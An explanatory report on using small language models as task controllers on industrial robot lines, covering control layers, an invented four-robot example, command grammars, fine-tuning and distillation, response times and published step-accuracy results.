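# Small language models as task controllers for industrial robots

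## What a task controller does on a robot line

Industrial robots have worked in factories since the 1960s, and most still repeat a fixed program. An engineer teaches the robot a set of positions and writes the order in which the arm visits them, and the robot follows that order until someone rewrites it. Cameras and force sensors later let robots handle parts that lie slightly out of place. In *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics*, a review from Tsinghua University, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that these sensors made individual skills more flexible but left the overall task as rigid as before. A robot that can find a misplaced part still needs new programming before it can do a different job.

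On a production line, several robots work on the same product in turn, and the task controller decides which job each robot does next. It selects an operation, such as "pick housing" or "drive screws", that an engineer has already programmed and that other software can call by name. Other equipment controls how the arm moves during the operation. On a conventional line, the task controller is usually a list of steps in an industrial computer. Researchers have begun to replace it with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. It is less clear whether a model small enough to run on a computer beside the robot can be trusted with the job, and the answer depends a good deal on the rest of the system.

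### The layers of control

Engineers divide factory control into levels that run at different speeds, usually following ISA-95, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* describes level 0 as the physical process, level 1 as the sensors and actuators, level 2 as automatic control, level 3 as production management and level 4 as business planning. Business planning covers time frames from months down to shifts, and production management from shifts down to seconds, according to the trade magazine Control Global. Level 2 responds in fractions of a second. The fastest control loops run in cycles of milliseconds or microseconds, according to ISA's *Beyond the pyramid*.

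On a robot line the layers look roughly like this:

| Layer | What it decides | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Production planning and management | Which product to make, how many, and when | Months down to seconds |
| Task controller | Which operation each robot does next | Seconds |
| PLC | Whether the conditions for a machine action hold, and which outputs to switch | Fractions of a second |
| Robot motion controller | The path, speed and joint positions of the arm | Milliseconds |
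| Safety system | Whether a machine must stop to protect a person | Fractions of a second, independently of the other layers |

The task controller falls on the border between levels 2 and 3. Robot operations last seconds, so the controller can take a noticeable part of a second to choose the next one without holding up the line. A language model could therefore conceivably work at this level, but hardly at any level below it.

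A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs fixed control logic in a steady cycle. According to TechTarget's *programmable logic controller (PLC)*, the processor scans its inputs, runs its program, sets its outputs and starts again. An engineer can read the program and work out what it will do for a given combination of inputs and stored values. Nobody can yet do that for a language model, which causes much of the difficulty of using one in a factory.

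PLCs also contain most of a line's interlocks, which are fixed logic that blocks a machine action until set conditions are met. For example, an interlock may keep a press's ram up until a sensor confirms that a part is in the clamp. If the task controller commands the press too early, the PLC blocks the command and the ram stays up. An interlock can prevent only the errors that its programmed conditions cover and the sensors can detect.

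A safety function, such as stopping a robot when a guard opens, is one whose failure could immediately raise the risk of injury. Some interlocks, most commonly guard-door switches, are part of safety functions, but many protect only the product or the machine. Safety functions run on separate equipment, for which machine-safety standards set much stricter requirements. Shern (2026), in *Why Industrial Operators Need Open Platform Ecosystems For AI-Driven Robotics*, also names AI, motion control and safety as distinct systems that manufacturers will have to connect. Because of this separation, a poor choice by a task controller could spoil parts or stop production but should not be able to switch off a safety function.

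### An invented line with four robots

In this invented example, four robots assemble a metal housing with a bearing inside it. Robot 1 loads the housing. Robot 2 applies adhesive to the bearing seat. Robot 3 presses the bearing in, and robot 4 drives the screws and unloads the finished part.

The line has two precedence rules. A precedence rule states that one operation must be finished before another starts: here adhesive comes before bearing, and bearing before screws. Engineers draw such rules as a dependency graph, a diagram of operations with arrows from each one to those that must wait for it, without loops. For this product the graph is a plain chain:

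load housing → apply adhesive → press bearing → drive screws → unload

Robots 2 and 3 also reach into a shared zone, and they must never be in it together. This is a mutual-exclusion rule, meaning that two operations must never run at the same time. The dependency graph cannot express this rule because an arrow fixes which operation goes first, whereas here either robot may go first as long as the other stays out. The two arms can therefore collide even when the operations on each housing follow the right order, for example if robot 2 applies adhesive to one housing while robot 3 presses a bearing into the previous one.

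The task controller needs the line state as well as the recipe for each part. The line state is the record of where each part is, what has been done to it and what each machine is doing. If the record shows adhesive on a housing that has none, even a controller whose logic is correct will call for the bearing and produce a dry joint, and the part may look normal from outside.

Suppose each robot makes 4 decisions per part. For robot 2 these could be to enter the shared zone, apply the adhesive, check it and withdraw. At 120 parts an hour, the line makes

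4 robots × 4 decisions × 120 parts = 1,920 decisions an hour.

That is one decision about every 1.9 seconds across the line, or one every 7.5 seconds for each robot. A fixed program gets the order right every time because the order is built in. A language model makes each decision anew and can get any of them wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report that current large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, fail to reason about dependencies between operations. The models produce sequences that read sensibly but don't follow the actual logic of the process. This criticism concerns large models trained mostly on internet text, and there is no reason to expect that shrinking a model would fix the problem by itself.

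### Why replace a fixed sequence at all

If the four-robot line made the same part all year, there would be little reason to use a language model as its task controller. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a University of Stuttgart doctoral thesis, is generally favourable to language models in factories, but it concludes that conventional PLC control remains more efficient and more reliable for simple, repetitive work with few operating scenarios. The argument for a language model therefore has to rest on lines whose work changes.

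The most familiar case is a product change. When a customer wants a seal instead of adhesive, or a second bearing, someone has to alter the sequence, the conditions attached to each step and often the robot programs. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025), a case study on RAPID, the programming language of ABB's robots, covers modifications ranging from changing one parameter to restructuring a program, and describes them as recurring often when an existing line has to meet new requirements. Xia adds that the layers of a traditional control system are tightly coupled, which makes reconfiguration costly, and that few people have the expertise to do it. A controller that accepts a new recipe in ordinary language would save some of this labour, if the operations in the recipe already exist.

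The other case is an event nobody planned for. If each of the four stations on the invented line can be in one of five conditions (working, waiting, jammed, out of parts, or holding a faulty part), there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, without counting the different ways the line could have reached each one. Engineers write responses for the common combinations and let the line stop for the rest. Xia argues more generally that states and task variants combine in too many ways for fixed rules to cover them all in advance, and that a language model can at least attempt a response to a situation it has no rule for.

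In Xia's laboratory system, fixed rules translate a change in a sensor signal into a time-stamped line of text, for example that a workpiece has reached a certain holder on conveyor C1. The model receives the recent events, its instructions and descriptions of the functions it may call. It replies with one function call, in this example a command to read the workpiece's radio tag. The control software executes the call and records the result as a new event, and the cycle repeats. In an earlier version, Xia had the model write a whole production plan before anything moved. Software or a person can check a complete plan in advance, but the plan may be out of date by its third step. Choosing one operation at a time lets the model respond to events as they happen, but leaves only seconds to catch a mistake.

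One of Xia's test cases shows how flexibility can lead to error. Conveyor C1 failed to move forward, and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. The generated command instead ran the conveyor in reverse, with the explanation that this might clear a jam. The idea had some merit, and a human rater gave the reasoning 3 points out of 5, but the command was wrong and could have injured someone reaching in to inspect the conveyor. A fixed program with no entry for the fault would most likely have stopped.

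A middle course is for a language model to write or revise the fixed sequence, an engineer to check it, and a PLC to run it. This provides most of the saving on product changes without using a model while the robots move. The main reasons to use a live task controller are then unforeseen events and product changes that are too frequent for an engineer to check each new sequence.

### Why a small model

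A language model's size is the number of its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, defines a small language model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough to serve one user. As of 2025, the paper counts most models under 10 billion parameters as small. Industrial computers can run larger models than a laptop can, so in this report a small language model is one that can run on local factory hardware, up to about 15 billion parameters.

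The best reasons for using a small language model as a task controller come from being able to run it on site. A robot that depends on a model in a remote data centre stops working when the connection drops, as the Latvian research institute EDI notes in describing its own local system. Even when the connection works, delays vary from call to call. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) cites these delays and concerns about sending operating data outside as reasons to keep control decisions on site. Mitsubishi Electric's *Domain-Specific Language Models for Manufacturing Industry* (2026) says that equipment manuals and incident records are often difficult to send off site, and *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* describes robot software as a carefully guarded business secret.

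Efficiency is the other consideration. According to the NVIDIA paper, running a 7-billion-parameter model involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, and adapting it to a new task takes only a few hours on a graphics processor. The paper also argues that software agents use a narrow slice of what a general model can do. The same is true of a task controller, which picks from a short list of operations and must answer in one fixed format. It doesn't need to be able to write essays or translate poetry.

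This argument comes from a company that sells the processors, and its evidence is mostly from general tests of reasoning, coding and tool use, none of them in a factory. The paper acknowledges the standard objection that a large model will understand language better than a small one of the same generation. In Xia's experience, too, weaker models, especially smaller ones, performed worse. Running a small model locally solves the problems of connection and secrecy, but it doesn't show that the model chooses correctly.

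### What factories use small models for in late 2026

Industrial companies have built small language models mainly to answer questions and write code. In both uses, a person stands between the model's output and the machine. A technician can disregard a bad answer, and an engineer can test code before loading it. When a model commands a robot live, its output reaches the robot within seconds, without a person checking it first.

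Mitsubishi Electric's 1.8-billion-parameter model answers questions. The company trained it on manuals and customer questions about its own factory-automation products, for uses such as finding the cause of a line stoppage. In a text-only test with two possible answers to each question, the model was right 77.24% of the time, compared with 52.03% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI, and 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that specialised training can matter more than size when the subject is one company's product range. However, the model's reliability was modest, since it got nearly one answer in four wrong, and the test covered product knowledge but not choosing operations. In a separate trial, the company ran a 3.7-billion-parameter model on two small circuit boards that could fit inside a machine. With optimised software, the model needed 2.4 gigabytes of memory on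 one board and 4.5 on the other, compared with the 14.9 it would have needed with ordinary software.

Rockwell Automation, a large American maker of PLCs, has concentrated on code. In November 2025 it announced a version of NVIDIA's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano model, tuned with data from the assistant in its engineering software and able to run on operator panels and on computers with no network connection (Rockwell Automation, 2025). It called early evaluations promising but published no figures. On 3 December 2026 it announced a demonstration of a "fully offline" agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by using other software (Rockwell Automation, 2026). *Rockwell & Nvidia unveil offline AI agents for factories* (Sugue, 2026) describes an agent that uses a tuned Nemotron model to write PLC code on an industrial PC, alongside Rockwell's usual programming software.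 A separate program limits the agent to the files, networks and systems that an approved task needs.

These access controls limit what the agent can reach but do not test whether its code is correct, so they would not catch a PLC program with a missing interlock. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) notes that the companies gave no results for code quality or safety validation, and that nothing in the demonstration indicates that the code is loaded automatically into a live controller. Rockwell expects to start selling the software that manages the agent in the first quarter of 2027.

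Work on commanding machines directly is at an earlier stage. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* describes a design in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model proposes control moves, a separate validator checks them, and another component guides the model when a proposal fails. *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025) presents a voice-control system for industrial robots that turns spoken requests into code and is intended for prototyping with real robots and local models. Xia connected a language model to physical production equipment, but the first such system used a large OpenAI model and ran in a laboratory with people watching throughout.

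EDI's system comes closest to using a small model as a task controller. A local model of under 15 billion parameters turns a spoken or written request into a sequence of robot skills such as "Pick", "Place" and "Go", and simpler software carries them out one by one. If any step fails, the whole plan counts as failed. The robot can execute these skills in any order, which EDI presents as an advantage, and for a general-purpose robot it probably is. On the four-robot line, however, nothing below the model would stop the bearing from going in before the adhesive unless someone added that check. EDI rates the system at technology readiness level 4 out of 9, which means it has been validated in a laboratory.

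None of these companies or research groups reports a small language model choosing operations on a running production line. Such a trial may well exist, since manufacturers have reasons to keep them private.

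## How a small model is turned into a controller

A language model can't read a sensor or start a motor, so a task controller that uses one needs other software to describe the production line in words and turn the model's reply into a machine command. Errors in this software can cause a bad decision just as the model's own errors can, because the model has no other source of information about the line.

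The Stuttgart system from Xia's thesis, outlined above, is one of the most detailed published designs. In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (2024), Xia, Jazdi and colleagues used it on a laboratory production system with conveyors, a storage station and a robot arm. The design accepts different language models, and the team tried several, from 7-billion-parameter models up to GPT-4o.

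### One decision, from sensor to machine

The Stuttgart design has three layers: the physical system of PLCs, conveyors and robots at the bottom, a digital twin in the middle, and the language models at the top. The digital twin is software that keeps an up-to-date digital copy of the equipment. It provides the models with descriptions of the equipment's state and with functions that start the equipment. One model acts as a manager and divides a request, such as fetching a white plastic cylinder, into smaller tasks. Other models act as operators, which are task controllers in the sense used here, and each controls one module, such as the storage station.

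Suppose a carrier arrives at conveyor C2. A proximity sensor labelled BG56 switches from 0 to 1, and the PLC passes the new value to the digital twin through OPC UA, a standard interface for exchanging data between industrial devices. A program called the data observer then applies a fixed rule and writes "BG56 detects a carrier at the infeed of conveyor C2", with the time and the source. A bit that means "motor on" at the PLC level may mean the start of a logistics task at the production planning level, so the data observer words the same change differently for different models.

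Engineers have to write all these rules in advance. If no rule covers a change, the model receives no event, and if the wording is wrong, the model works from a false statement. The published example seems to contain a wording error. The event places BG56 on conveyor C2, but the equipment description in the same prompt places it at one end of C1, and the expected command starts C1. A more serious error on the four-robot line would be a rule that generates "adhesive applied" whenever robot 2 withdraws, even if no adhesive came out of the nozzle.

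The new event goes into a shared log, and each operator's software selects the events that concern its own module. This keeps the prompt, the text that the model receives, reasonably short, but an engineer has to decide beforehand what to leave out. If the controller for robot 3 receives only robot 3's events, its prompt doesn't include whether robot 2 is in the shared zone.

Besides the recent events, the prompt describes the operator's role, the sensors and actuators, the functions the model may call and the required format of the reply. It also includes standard operating procedures for responding to particular conditions. An engineer would put the precedence rules of the four-robot line in these procedures, but nothing in the prompt can force the model to follow them. Xia and colleagues observed that when the procedures did not cover a situation, the models usually relied on common sense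 and were not always right.

An event log has the drawback that the model must work out the present state of the line from its history. In a separate simulation study, Xia instead gave the models a snapshot of the current state at each step. For the four-robot line, a snapshot might read:

```
housing H117: adhesive applied, at station 3
housing H118: loaded, no adhesive, at station 2
shared zone: occupied by robot 3
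robot 2: waiting
```

The form of the description can affect the quality of the plan. *A Hierarchical LLM-Based Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Orchestration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared plain text with a structured record of objects, their relations and the robots' operating rules. In tests set in a simulated power plant, the structured record made planning more reliable for the larger models. A local model with 20 billion parameters achieved the highest planning success rate, 91.7%. That model is somewhat above this report's size limit, and the benefit may not carry over to smaller models.

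The Stuttgart model outputs a short reason followed by one command, both in JSON, a common text format for structured data. In this case the command is `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)`, which runs conveyor C1 forward for 13 seconds. Asking for the reason first is meant to improve the decision, and engineers can inspect the reason afterwards. A plausible reason can still come with a wrong command, as in the jammed-conveyor case described earlier.

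A program called the command handler then reads the reply and matches the command to a function of the digital twin. Software at this point can reject a reply that it can't read, a function that doesn't exist or a value outside the permitted range. It also needs a rule for what the robot should do after a rejection. *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of three robots driving to a goal, one guided by the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 and two by 70-billion-parameter models. When a reply was unreadable, the robot kept its previous driving policy, and when a single value was missing or invalid, the software used a default. This is reasonable for driving towards a goal, but on an assembly line, repeating the previous command could press a second bearing into the same housing, so waiting is usually safer.

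An accepted command travels to the PLC or robot through OPC UA or the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS). It can still fail there. Xia gives the examples of a conveyor that is offline or occupied, and of a function that the system lists but nobody has implemented. The command may also be out of date when it arrives, because the prompt describes the line as it was when the software assembled it, and another robot may have entered the shared zone since then. The PLC's interlock therefore has to check the zone again when the command is executed.

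The last hand-over is from the machine back to the line state. The Stuttgart log records the command, the start of the movement and the later sensor signals as separate events, because a conveyor can run for 13 seconds without the carrier arriving. If the software marked an operation as finished as soon as it sent the command, it would count a stuck carrier as delivered, and the model would base its next decision on that error.

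### Limiting the model to valid commands

Malformed replies are the easiest of these faults to remove. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. With grammar-constrained output, an engineer writes formal rules for a command's format, and the software excludes every token that would break them before it picks.

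For robot 2 on the invented line, the grammar could be as short as this:

```
command   ::= "robot_2." operation | "wait" | "call_supervisor"
operation ::= "enter_shared_zone" | "apply_adhesive"
            | "check_adhesive" | "withdraw"
```

This grammar prevents the model from replying "robot 2 should go in now", misspelling an operation or sending a command to a fifth robot. It allows `robot_2.enter_shared_zone` at any moment, however, because it contains no information about where robot 3 is. In the snapshot above, robot 3 is still in the zone, so that command would send one arm towards the other unless an interlock blocked it. The same command is correct a few seconds later, when robot 3 has left.

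Software could rebuild the grammar before every decision to include only the operations permitted at that moment. To do so, it would have to apply the precedence and mutual-exclusion rules to the current line state. The software would then be checking the order of operations outside the model and using the grammar to enforce it.

The grammar should always include "wait" and "call_supervisor", or similar options. Without them, the model would have to return one of robot 2's four operations even when none of them was safe.

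In *Ask, Reason, Assist*, Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of constraining a model's output to a grammar. They used Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, to translate English navigation instructions into temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and in what order. They trained the model further on 6,000 examples and gave it a prompt with five worked examples and a description of the grammar. The constraint raised the share of well-formed formulas from 99.8% to 100%, but accuracy was 98.98% in both cases, so about one well-formed formula in a hundred was still wrong.

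Nearly half of the wrong formulas were stricter than the English sentence, so a robot that obeyed one would still have done what the sentence required. On an assembly line, this would be like a robot waiting when it could have moved, which wastes time but does no damage.

Describing the grammar in the prompt mattered more than the constraint. Without the description, accuracy fell to about 85%. Constraints can also make a model perform worse if they force it to write in an unfamiliar way, so Choe and colleagues allowed optional spaces and brackets. A grammar for robot commands should be no stricter about style than the parser requires.

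### Teaching a small model the job

A general-purpose model has no training on a particular production line. An engineer can put the missing knowledge in the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples of the job. To collect such examples, the Stuttgart team had a person operate the equipment in place of the model, using the command interface, while the digital twin recorded the events. The person then described the task. This produced 100 examples, each pairing a complete prompt with the correct command and a reason for it. About two thirds of the commands were routine, and the rest dealt with events that the procedures did not cover.

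Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded reply more likely. Only the reply counts towards the training error, so the model learns to answer prompts, not to write them. Most of the Stuttgart models improved considerably, as the next section reports. However, Xia and colleagues seem to have trained and tested the models on the same 100 cases. The scores therefore show that a small model can learn a machine's known routine, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle events that were not in its training data.

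Fine-tuning also has side effects. One 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral became unstable and produced useless repeated text. In a related experiment with limited results, the team found that smaller models were generally more prone than larger ones to overfit (learn the examples too literally) and to lose earlier abilities. Xia warns that training changes how a model responds to every input, and considers it desirable only when engineers know well which inputs to expect.

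On a line that changes often, the recipe is better placed in the prompt than in the fine-tuning data, because an engineer can read it there and change it in a minute. If the training examples always put adhesive before the bearing, the model may keep including the adhesive step after the customer has switched to a seal. Fine-tuning is better suited to things that stay the same from product to product, such as the format of commands and the meaning of sensor events.

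Recording thousands of training examples by hand would be slow. Distillation avoids this by using a large model to write them for a small one. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (Ravichandran, Hounie et al., 2025) presents PRISM, a method that needs little more from the engineer than an existing planner and a description of the robot's possible actions and observations. GPT-4o generates an environment in text, for example a set of connected regions with objects in them, and suitable tasks. PRISM hides part of the environment, and GPT-4o then works through each task by choosing an action, receiving a simulated result and choosing again. PRISM discards any attempt that does not finish within a set number of steps.

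The remaining attempts become training data for Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta. Training changes only a small set of added parameters, which can be as few as 6 million, and leaves the original ones alone. The team trained the model separately for three existing robot planners, with 3,200, 1,500 and 1,000 examples. The success rates were as follows:

| Task | Test setting | Llama 3B before | Llama 3B after PRISM | GPT-4o |
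|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping and exploration | Real ground robot and drone | 13.5% | 92.0% | 98.1% |
| Rearranging objects on a table | Simulation | 10.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Household tasks | Simulation | 1.8% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

Ravichandran and colleagues summarise the gain from distillation as a rise in the small model's performance from 10–20% to over 93% of GPT-4o's. These percentages measure performance relative to GPT-4o, not the share of tasks completed. In the household simulation, the small model came close to GPT-4o but still failed more than four tasks in five. Distillation can bring a small model near the large model's level, but that may be far too low for a factory.

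Training nevertheless improved the small model a lot. Before training, it sometimes called functions incorrectly, and one of its plans required the robot to hold two blocks at once. The mapping results are perhaps the most relevant to a factory, because they come from real robots and include tasks with exact instructions. On these fully specified mapping tasks, the trained model and GPT-4o both succeeded every time. On exploration tasks with vague instructions, the trained model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 83.3% for GPT-4o.

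The quality of the examples also mattered. In a small test with eleven tasks, the full method succeeded on ten. It succeeded on seven when no part of the environment was hidden, and on five when unfinished attempts stayed in the training data. PRISM's filter removes attempts that run out of steps, but an attempt that GPT-4o wrongly declares finished can remain.

A factory could filter more strictly by using software to remove any example that violates the dependency graph. For situations that the rules cover completely, an ordinary program could write the correct commands without a large model. The large model is useful mainly for examples of unplanned events, which are also the hardest to check automatically.

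*Ro-SLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a large model to train small models that run on drones and write operating code. The large model first generates varied instructions and, with minimal human help, the correct code for each. It then rewrites the instructions to resemble real applications. During fine-tuning, it also serves as the reward function, so its scores guide the changes to the small model. Wang and colleagues report that the small model, initially unable to support the drone tasks, approached the large model's performance after training.

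Scoring lets the small model learn from its own attempts as well as from examples, but the model can also learn behaviour that the large model wrongly rewards. *SmallPlan* (2025), a method for planning robots' routes, takes part of its reward from a simulator, which gives a bonus when the robot completes the task. The small model imitates a large one for the first few rounds, until the format of its replies is stable, and then learns from the simulated results. On an assembly line, a simulator could penalise a dry joint or a collision directly if it modelled the adhesive and the shared zone correctly.

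### Answering within the cycle

At 120 parts an hour, each robot on the invented line has 30 seconds per part and makes four decisions in that time. If the robot stands still while the model works, every decision reduces the time left for assembly.

Ravichandran and colleagues timed 60 queries to their 3-billion-parameter model on a ground robot with a workstation graphics processor. GPT-4o averaged 3.64 seconds per response over a good wired connection, and the local model was within 0.2 seconds of that. When the team added 200 milliseconds of network delay, GPT-4o's average rose to 4.90 seconds, while the local model was unaffected. Four decisions at about 3.6 seconds each would take nearly half of the 30 seconds.

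The 12-billion-parameter model used by Choe and colleagues was much faster, although it is four times as large. On a high-end consumer graphics card, it took 0.58 seconds per formula without the grammar constraint and 0.80 with it. Four constrained decisions would take 3.2 seconds, or about a tenth of the time available for each part. The difference in speed probably comes mostly from the length of the replies, and partly from the hardware. The mapping version of the PRISM model writes out its goal, the relevant part of the map, its reasoning and a plan, whereas a formula is only a few words long. Lengthening the prompt from five worked examples to twenty increased the constrained model's time to 1.19 seconds.

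If one computer served all four robots, it would have to answer a request every 1.9 seconds on average. A model that takes 0.8 seconds per answer could keep up, though simultaneous requests would have to queue, but one that takes 3.6 seconds would fall behind. The slowest answers also matter because a single late one can hold up the next station, and the fallback has to cover any that miss the deadline.

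Engineers can reduce the waiting in several ways. The model can leave out the reason and write only the command, but then engineers lose a useful record. The software can request the next decision while the current operation is still running, but the line state may change before the robot uses the answer. In the simulation by Dong and colleagues, the language models revised the robots' policies only between rounds, and a small, fast neural network chose every movement. Similarly, on an assembly line, a model could revise the sequence between batches, and a PLC could run it.

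Quantization shortens the response itself. It stores each of the model's weights, the parameters it multiplies its inputs by, with fewer bits. This helps because a computer has to read all the weights from memory for every token it produces, as Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* explains. The article puts the memory speed of mobile devices at 50 to 90 gigabytes per second. An 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. At 90 gigabytes per second, the upper limits are therefore:

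16 bits: 90 ÷ 16 ≈ 5.6 tokens per second

4 bits: 90 ÷ 4 ≈ 22.5 tokens per second

A reply of 40 tokens would take at least 7.1 seconds in the first case and 1.8 seconds in the second, not counting prompt processing. An industrial computer with a good graphics processor has much faster memory, but the ratio between the two times is the same.

Comp 

Compressing a model rounds its weights, and the effect on a particular decision is hard to predict. PrismML, a company that sells compressed models, says that its 8-billion-parameter model with 1-bit weights scores 72 on a benchmark where full-precision models of that size score 74. The benchmark measures general ability, and a small drop in the average could hide a larger one on a rare type of decision. Engineers should therefore test the compressed model they intend to install, not the original.

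### Why the same prompt can give different commands

Unlike a PLC program, a language model can give different outputs for the same input, mainly because of how the software picks each token. Suppose robot 3 is in the shared zone and the model gives "wait" a probability of 97% and "enter_shared_zone" 3%. If the software picks at random according to these probabilities, it will send robot 2 into the zone about 3 times in 100. If it always takes the most likely token, it will choose "wait" every time, which makes this setting the obvious choice for a task controller.

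Small differences can remain even then. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A graphics processor may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling. This rarely matters when one token is much more likely than the others, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher. The rest of the reply may then differ too.

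In practice, the prompt is rarely identical from run to run, because it contains new times and part numbers, and two events that happen almost together may appear in either order. Xia observes that repeatability can be solved in theory, but that unpredictable disturbances in the input can still cause results to vary. The thesis acknowledges variation between runs but does not measure it.

Choe and colleagues ran each test three times, changing both the worked examples in the prompt and the sentences to translate. When the prompt had five examples and no description of the grammar, accuracy averaged 85% with a spread of 8.65 percentage points. With the description, the spread was 0.17 points. These figures reflect changes in the test sentences as well as the prompt, but they suggest that a well-specified prompt makes a model's behaviour steadier.

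Repeatable output makes faults easier to investigate, because an engineer who has saved the prompt, settings and model version can reproduce a bad command. But repeatable output can still be wrong. If the model assigns a slightly higher probability to "enter_shared_zone" than to "wait" while robot 3 is in the zone, software that always takes the most likely token will make the same mistake every time that situation occurs.

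## How often small models choose the right operation

The most direct test of small models in this role used the Stuttgart system described above. Xia and colleagues gave seven language models 100 situations from their laboratory production system and compared the models' commands with those a person had chosen. This measures step accuracy, the share of single decisions that are correct. Fine-tuning raised step accuracy from 37% to 96% for Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and from 65% to 97% for Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

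These models date from 2024, so the figures reflect what that generation could do. They are still useful because the prompts came from real equipment and the models had to do a task controller's job. Much of the newer evidence on small models comes from tests with software tools, which are less like factory work.

### One hundred decisions from a laboratory line

Each of the 100 test cases was a single decision. Of these, 68 were routine and 32 were exceptions for which the prompt gave no procedure, such as a missing part, a failed sensor or an abnormal request. A command counted as correct only if it matched the recorded one.

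This was a test on text, since the team scored the commands without running them on the equipment. The logs came from a person operating the line, so no model had to carry on from its own earlier mistake. The results for the three small models were as follows, with two larger ones for comparison:

| Model | Routine cases, before → after fine-tuning | Exceptions, before → after | All cases, before → after |
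|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% → 99% | 3% → 91% | 37% → 96% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63% → 97% | 69% → 97% | 65% → 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% → unusable | 63% → unusable | 45% → unusable |
| Llama-3-70B | 87% → 94% | 50% → 97% | 75% → 95% |
| GPT-4o | 100% → 100% | 41% → 100% | 81% → 100% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o got every routine case right, while the small models missed between 37% and 63% of them with the same prompts. The prompts evidently contained what a capable model needed, but the small models did not follow them reliably. This is a problem for anyone who wants to put the recipe in the prompt so that it is easy to change.

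Fine-tuning raised the routine scores of two small models to 97% and 99%. The models may have become better at following written procedures or may have memorized this machine's commands. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it used the same procedures as the training. An engineer could find out by changing a procedure, as a product change would, and running the cases again.

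Without any fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B handled 22 of the 32 exceptions correctly, while GPT-4o handled 13 and Llama-3-8B only one. This doesn't show that Qwen2-7B understood faults better than the much larger GPT-4o, because a model that tended to alert a supervisor would score well if that was the right answer in many of these cases. The two small models are similar in size but differed by 66 percentage points on the same exceptions, so size alone is a poor guide to which one to install.

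Fine-tuning worked well for only three of the six open-weight models. Mistral-7B became unusable, as described earlier. A larger Mistral model combining eight 7-billion-parameter networks improved from 29% to 45% overall but fell from 19% to 9% on exceptions. Qwen2-72B got slightly worse, falling from 70% to 66%. The team had run out of GPU capacity for that model, so it used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which, like PRISM, trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA may not be the cause of the decline, since other teams have used it successfully on small models.

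The summary table in Xia's thesis leaves out Mistral-7B and Qwen2-72B, and the discussion beside it gives a range of 95–100% after fine-tuning. That range fits the models that responded well, but a factory can't assume that the model it chooses to fine-tune will do the same.

Xia and colleagues did not consider the results good enough for direct control, because repetitive industrial work often requires 100% accuracy and anything less could cause stops and errors. They suggest using the models as assistants that propose the next action for a person to approve. The best small model made three mistakes in 100 decisions, which is too small a sample to estimate its true error rate precisely.

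### The conveyor that ran backwards

The percentages don't describe individual errors. In this test's jammed-conveyor case, mentioned earlier, the recorded answer was `alert_to_supervisor('conveyor C1 failure')`, but the model answered `conveyor_1_run('reverse', 2)`. Xia does not name the model, so the error can't be attributed to small model size.

The command had the right format, called an existing function and used values that the function accepts, so a grammar of valid commands would have accepted it. Besides a jam, the cause could have been a dead motor, a faulty sensor or a person's sleeve caught in the belt. Reversing is a reasonable response to only some of these, while alerting a supervisor is reasonable for all of them because it leaves the diagnosis to someone who can inspect the belt.

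The scoring counted this reply as one wrong answer out of 100. A model that stopped the line and called a supervisor when a routine command was needed would have received the same mark, although that mistake loses only a few minutes of production. After fine-tuning, three of Llama-3-8B's four remaining errors were on exceptions. An exact-match score doesn't show whether the model asked for help unnecessarily or moved something it should have left alone, so it can't establish whether those errors are tolerable. A factory test should count unsafe commands separately from needless stops.

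### Small models choosing software tools

Far larger tests exist for function calling, in which a model reads a request, selects functions from a list and fills in their arguments. A command such as `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)` has the same form as a function call. The functions in these tests look up flights or fetch data, for example, so the results give some evidence of a model's ability to produce a correct command but little evidence of its knowledge of machines.

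Kavathekar, Donakanti and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Tasks*, tested five models with 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on up to 55,000 examples and tested them on 5,000 others. With only instructions to go on, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B was the one model that produced any readable replies, and only 7% of the time. With three worked examples in the prompt, 89% of its replies were readable and 47% were fully correct. After fine-tuning, the two best models scored as follows:

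| Measure | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is readable | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Right functions chosen | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Right argument names | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Right argument values | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Whole answer correct | 80.7% | 83.3% |

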